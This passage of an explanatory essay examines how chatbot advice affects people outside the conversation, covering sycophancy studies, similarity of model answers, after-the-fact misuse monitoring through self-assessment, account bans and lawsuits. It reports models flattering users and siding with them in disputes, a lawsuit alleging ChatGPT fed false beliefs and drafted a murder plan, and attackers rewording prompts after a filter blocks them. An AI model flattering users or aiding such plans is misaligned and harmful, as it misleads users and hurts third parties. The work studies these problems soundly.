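A fixed weight would also be wrong in some cases. A woman asking how to leave a violent husband should get help even if he would be much happier if she stayed. Any system that takes outsiders into account has to distinguish the husband from the brother, usually after hearing only one side of the story.

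### How flattery affects people outside the chat

The best evidence about real disputes comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested how often 11 models approve of a user's actions. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did.

One set of questions came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members judge whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the verdict went against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In an example that The Decoder quotes from the study, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. In the top reply, a forum member explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

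The 51% is a rough figure. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint that the models had to reply to these posts with only a verdict, so they could not add a qualification. The researchers also tested the models between March and August 2025, and newer ones may well behave differently.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes where the forum had sided against the poster, such as a conflict with extended family. They read an answer saying they were either in the right or in the wrong, then wrote a message to the other person. The first experiment also varied whether the answer sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

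In the third experiment, participants had to recall a real conflict that closely resembled one of four types, for example excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. More than half of the 1,713 recruits couldn't and dropped out. The final 800 discussed their conflict with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

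Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The second rating combined three statements about apologising, doing something to improve matters and changing their own behaviour. The figures below compare the flattering answers with the critical ones.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
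|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The 10% fall in the live chats is about half a point on a seven-point scale. That is modest, but it followed a single conversation about a real event in the participant's life. Neither the tone of the answer nor its supposed source made a significant difference to these results, even though people trusted the answer less when they thought it came from an AI.

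The messages participants wrote to the other person show a similar effect. Of the participants who had read a critical answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

Users nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. A company that tuned a model on these ratings would select for answers that make users less likely to apologize to the other person.

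However, the experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from critical answers making people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues left it out because participants often read neutral answers as approval. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do, and no one asked the other person whether they received an apology or wanted one. In the live chats, nobody had established that the user was at fault, so some of the participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

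### What a reader could have noticed

In an exploratory analysis from the same study, the flattering answers were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This result is more encouraging for judging answers by their text, because a grader can check for these omissions without knowing how the dispute ended.

The defect was therefore visible in the text, but the users who rated the responses either missed it or didn't mind it. Paid annotators or a model judge with the right instructions could do better. A rubric for the £500 question could award points for considering why the brother hasn't paid. This would be an easy improvement, and a useful one because distorted beliefs in the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied were most often about what another person thinks or feels.

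Such a rubric would help only to a limited extent. An answer can mention the brother's feelings in one sentence and still conclude that he is a parasite. Models trained on the rubric would learn to insert that sentence, since that is the easiest way to get the points. Even an answer that considers his side in good faith can be wrong about him, because the only account of his behaviour comes from the man he owes money to.

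### Harm that no single answer contains

Some harm depends on how many people get the same advice. Suppose a rumour spreads that a bank is in trouble. The bank can survive if up to 30% of its depositors leave. Telling one depositor to move her savings is sensible and has practically no effect on the bank. But if every depositor asked the same model and followed its advice, the bank would survive if the model gave this answer 20% of the time and collapse if it did so 45% of the time.

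These are the probabilities of answer A before and after tuning. The text is identical in both cases, so a grader who read it would give it the same score. The difference is in the distribution, which the KL penalty, the temperature and the reward model all help to set.

Mistakes also add up differently when everyone gets advice from the same model. Suppose a thousand human advisers each advise a thousand people, and each adviser independently has a 10% chance of a blind spot that makes all their advice bad. The number of people who get bad advice will probably be close to 100,000. If one model with the same 10% chance advises all million people, the expected number is still 100,000, but either everyone gets bad advice or no one does. If everyone does, there will be nobody with good advice to warn them.

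In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended questions from real users. They converted the answers into vectors and compared them to measure similarity. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question exceeded 0.8, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Switching to another company's model didn't add much variety, since the average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success. Sampling with min-p at a temperature of 2 reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

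A reanalysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, has since weakened this evidence considerably. They point out that answers to unrelated questions are a poor comparison, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Among pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

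Neither paper compares the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. Whether this is evidence of a hive mind depends on how many people would also say "river". Time was also one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. They leave open whether the effect is real.

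When models give advice, a shared tendency matters more than shared wording. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from seven developers. On average, the models sided with the poster in about half of the disputes where the forum had not. If newer models still have that tendency, it affects the other people in such disputes whichever chatbot the user opens. No study has measured whether this has made families or friendships worse across a population.

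People can also combine answers that each look harmless into something harmful, and a check that examines one answer at a time will miss it. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool for part of this problem, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for misuse spread across many requests. The tool serves business customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't retain, and the data stays in the customer's own cloud. It entered public beta in November 2026.

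### Checks after the answer has gone out

The filters described earlier work before or during delivery. Providers also review conversations afterward, when they can consider everything the user asked and, for some purposes, everything else the same customer did that day.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newest method, in which Claude reviews its own conversation. After each response, the software appends a short hidden instruction, and Claude writes a compact assessment. It records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, followed by a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and doesn't need to process it again.

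On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier is also a model working from the same text, so the 78% is a rate of agreement between the two. Anthropic may find a different share of the conversations that lead to someone getting hurt.

A false-positive rate of 1% also produces a lot of false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful. In a million conversations, the numbers would be:

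| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 780 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,770 |

Only 780 of the 10,770 flags, or about 7%, would be correct. If 1 in 100 conversations were harmful, 44% of flags would be correct, and if 1 in 10,000 were, under 1% would be.

This is acceptable for deciding what to look at next, though it would be a terrible basis for blocking answers or calling the police. A mistaken flag takes up some reviewing time and the user never notices it, so Anthropic can tolerate a false-positive rate here that is 20 times the flag rate of its second-generation filter.

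Grouping flags by customer makes them much more informative. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news account of the method, reports that Anthropic does this every night and refers customers with several serious flags to its safety staff. A customer with 100 harmless conversations a day gets one flag on average. If the errors were independent, that customer would get ten or more flags on fewer than one day in ten million. A customer with 20 harmful conversations among the 100 would average about 16 flags.

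The errors aren't independent, because a crime writer or a charity for abuse victims may set off the same false alarm every day. A person still has to read the conversations before anyone acts.

The same account gives a good reason to run the method in the background. When Anthropic tested it as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because a block shows an attacker which wording to change. An attacker who gets a normal answer doesn't learn that they were flagged. But the answer has already reached them by then, so the check can only prevent later harmful conversations.

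凤凰网 reports that self-assessment of past traffic from a single API customer found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, self-assessment also led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. The victims in both cases were outside the conversation, so they could not have rated an answer.

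### Acting against an account

When Anthropic found a harmful customer using Claude through another company's product, it used to have to either cut off the whole company or do nothing to the account. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a platform or reseller identify the end customer behind each request. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer alone, and the platform can check which of its customers are restricted.

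This probably protects outsiders better as well as being fairer to the innocent. The threshold formula for filters also applies to bans, so the provider can justify acting on weaker evidence when a mistaken ban would affect one customer instead of thousands.

OpenAI also reports some users to law enforcement. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals concerned a real threat or how many led police to visit someone who was writing fiction. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, which could help if it includes outcomes.

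OpenAI announced at the same time that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, even where the information is available on other websites. It won't reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons. This rule applies "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so it is a clear case of judging the content alone.

Other measures in the announcement depend on who is asking and what they have written before. ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. It will also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if their questions look innocent. If a user fixates on seriously harming another person, ChatGPT will be able to end the conversation, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats.

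This combination is sensible, but in adopting it OpenAI concedes part of its case for safe completions, which was that a provider can judge an answer without guessing the user's intentions. For violence against others, the company has decided to consider earlier conversations as well as the answer. The first rule disadvantages historians and novelists, and the second requires the company to watch its users more closely.

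Findings from deployed models can also change later answers. Anthropic explains that when its checks identify harmful outputs, its safety staff can work with the fine-tuning teams to update the reward models used in training or adjust a deployed model's system prompt. However, these findings are mostly judgments that some text broke a policy. The £500 question breaks no policy, so Anthropic would never learn from a flag that answer A had been hard on thousands of brothers.

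### Courts and legal duties

A lawsuit is one of the few procedures in which someone examines both the conversation and what happened afterward. It also lets an injured person who was not part of the conversation, or their family, present their case.

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers such a case against OpenAI. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman in North Carolina to believe, falsely, that her husband abused her and intended to leave her penniless in a divorce. It also alleges that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it, and that OpenAI puts engagement ahead of safety. The report describes no court finding on any of these allegations.

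If the account is accurate, two different failures occurred. A filter or a well-trained model should have caught a murder plan, because the danger is clear from the text itself. The alleged earlier messages about the husband would have been much harder to catch. A reply that accepts a wife's description of an abusive husband is right when the description is true, and a grader who sees only one message cannot check whether it is. Answer A has the same problem, but the possible consequences here are far worse.

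Other suits concern harm to users themselves. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. That claim is also unproven. The transcript in such a case contains the words of the person who was at risk. When that person is instead the user's husband or brother, the transcript contains only the user's description of him.

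Courts will probably do little for people in the brother's position. Lawsuits are expensive and mostly follow the worst outcomes, and someone who lost touch with a relative after a chatbot advised that relative is unlikely to know about the advice.

Some legal duties already concern effects on other people. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or anyone else. The ban applies even if nobody intended this effect. The Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to anyone's health. US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but doesn't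 require them to search for it.

Providers sometimes do more than these laws require. In November 2026, OpenAI released a tool for detecting child abuse material and offered support to police investigators, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

The laws set a high threshold. An ordinary flattering answer about a family loan is probably not a purposefully manipulative technique, and losing touch with a brother is probably not the kind of significant harm regulators mean. The laws therefore apply to extreme cases, which the content rules mostly cover too, and do little to reduce small harms to large numbers of people.

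### Evidence that would settle it

Providers could answer part of the question from records they already have. Anthropic and OpenAI have both banned or reported accounts after human review. Graders who know nothing about the customer could judge each account's responses one at a time, in random order and mixed with ordinary ones. The providers could then publish the share of accounts in which at least one response looked harmful by itself.

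If that share were 95%, judging single responses well would catch nearly all known abusers, and providers would have less reason to analyse users' histories. If it were 50%, even a perfect check of single responses would miss half of them. The test would leave out abusers whom nobody has caught, who are probably the best at looking harmless, so the true share is likely to be lower than the measured one.

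Bad advice needs a different study, because providers have no records of what happened to the other person. Researchers could recruit pairs of people in a minor dispute, such as siblings, flatmates or couples, with both people's consent. They would randomly assign one person in each pair to discuss the dispute with a flattering chatbot, an ordinary one or one that always considers the other side. A few weeks later, they would ask the other person how things were between the two of them, without saying which version had given the advice.

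Meanwhile, graders who had seen only the prompts and answers would predict how the other person would fare under each version. Individual predictions would often be wrong, since so much depends on the people involved, but the averages should be informative. If the graders correctly predicted which version was best for the other person, and by roughly how much, developers could use their predictions directly in the reward. If not, developers would need outcome data from outsiders before claiming to protect them.

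The formula used for the trial of delayed ratings gives about 390 pairs in each group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and 1,570 to detect 0.1. Even a university could afford that. Recruiting the pairs would be harder, because the people most likely to be harmed by bad advice are those in bitter quarrels, who are also the least likely to sign up together.

Neither study would detect harm from giving many people the same answer, because a few hundred pairs are too few to change how a community behaves. To detect it, researchers would have to assign whole groups, such as universities, to either one model or a deliberately varied mixture, and compare how the groups fared. They would also need people's own answers to the same questions to tell how much of the similarity comes from the models.
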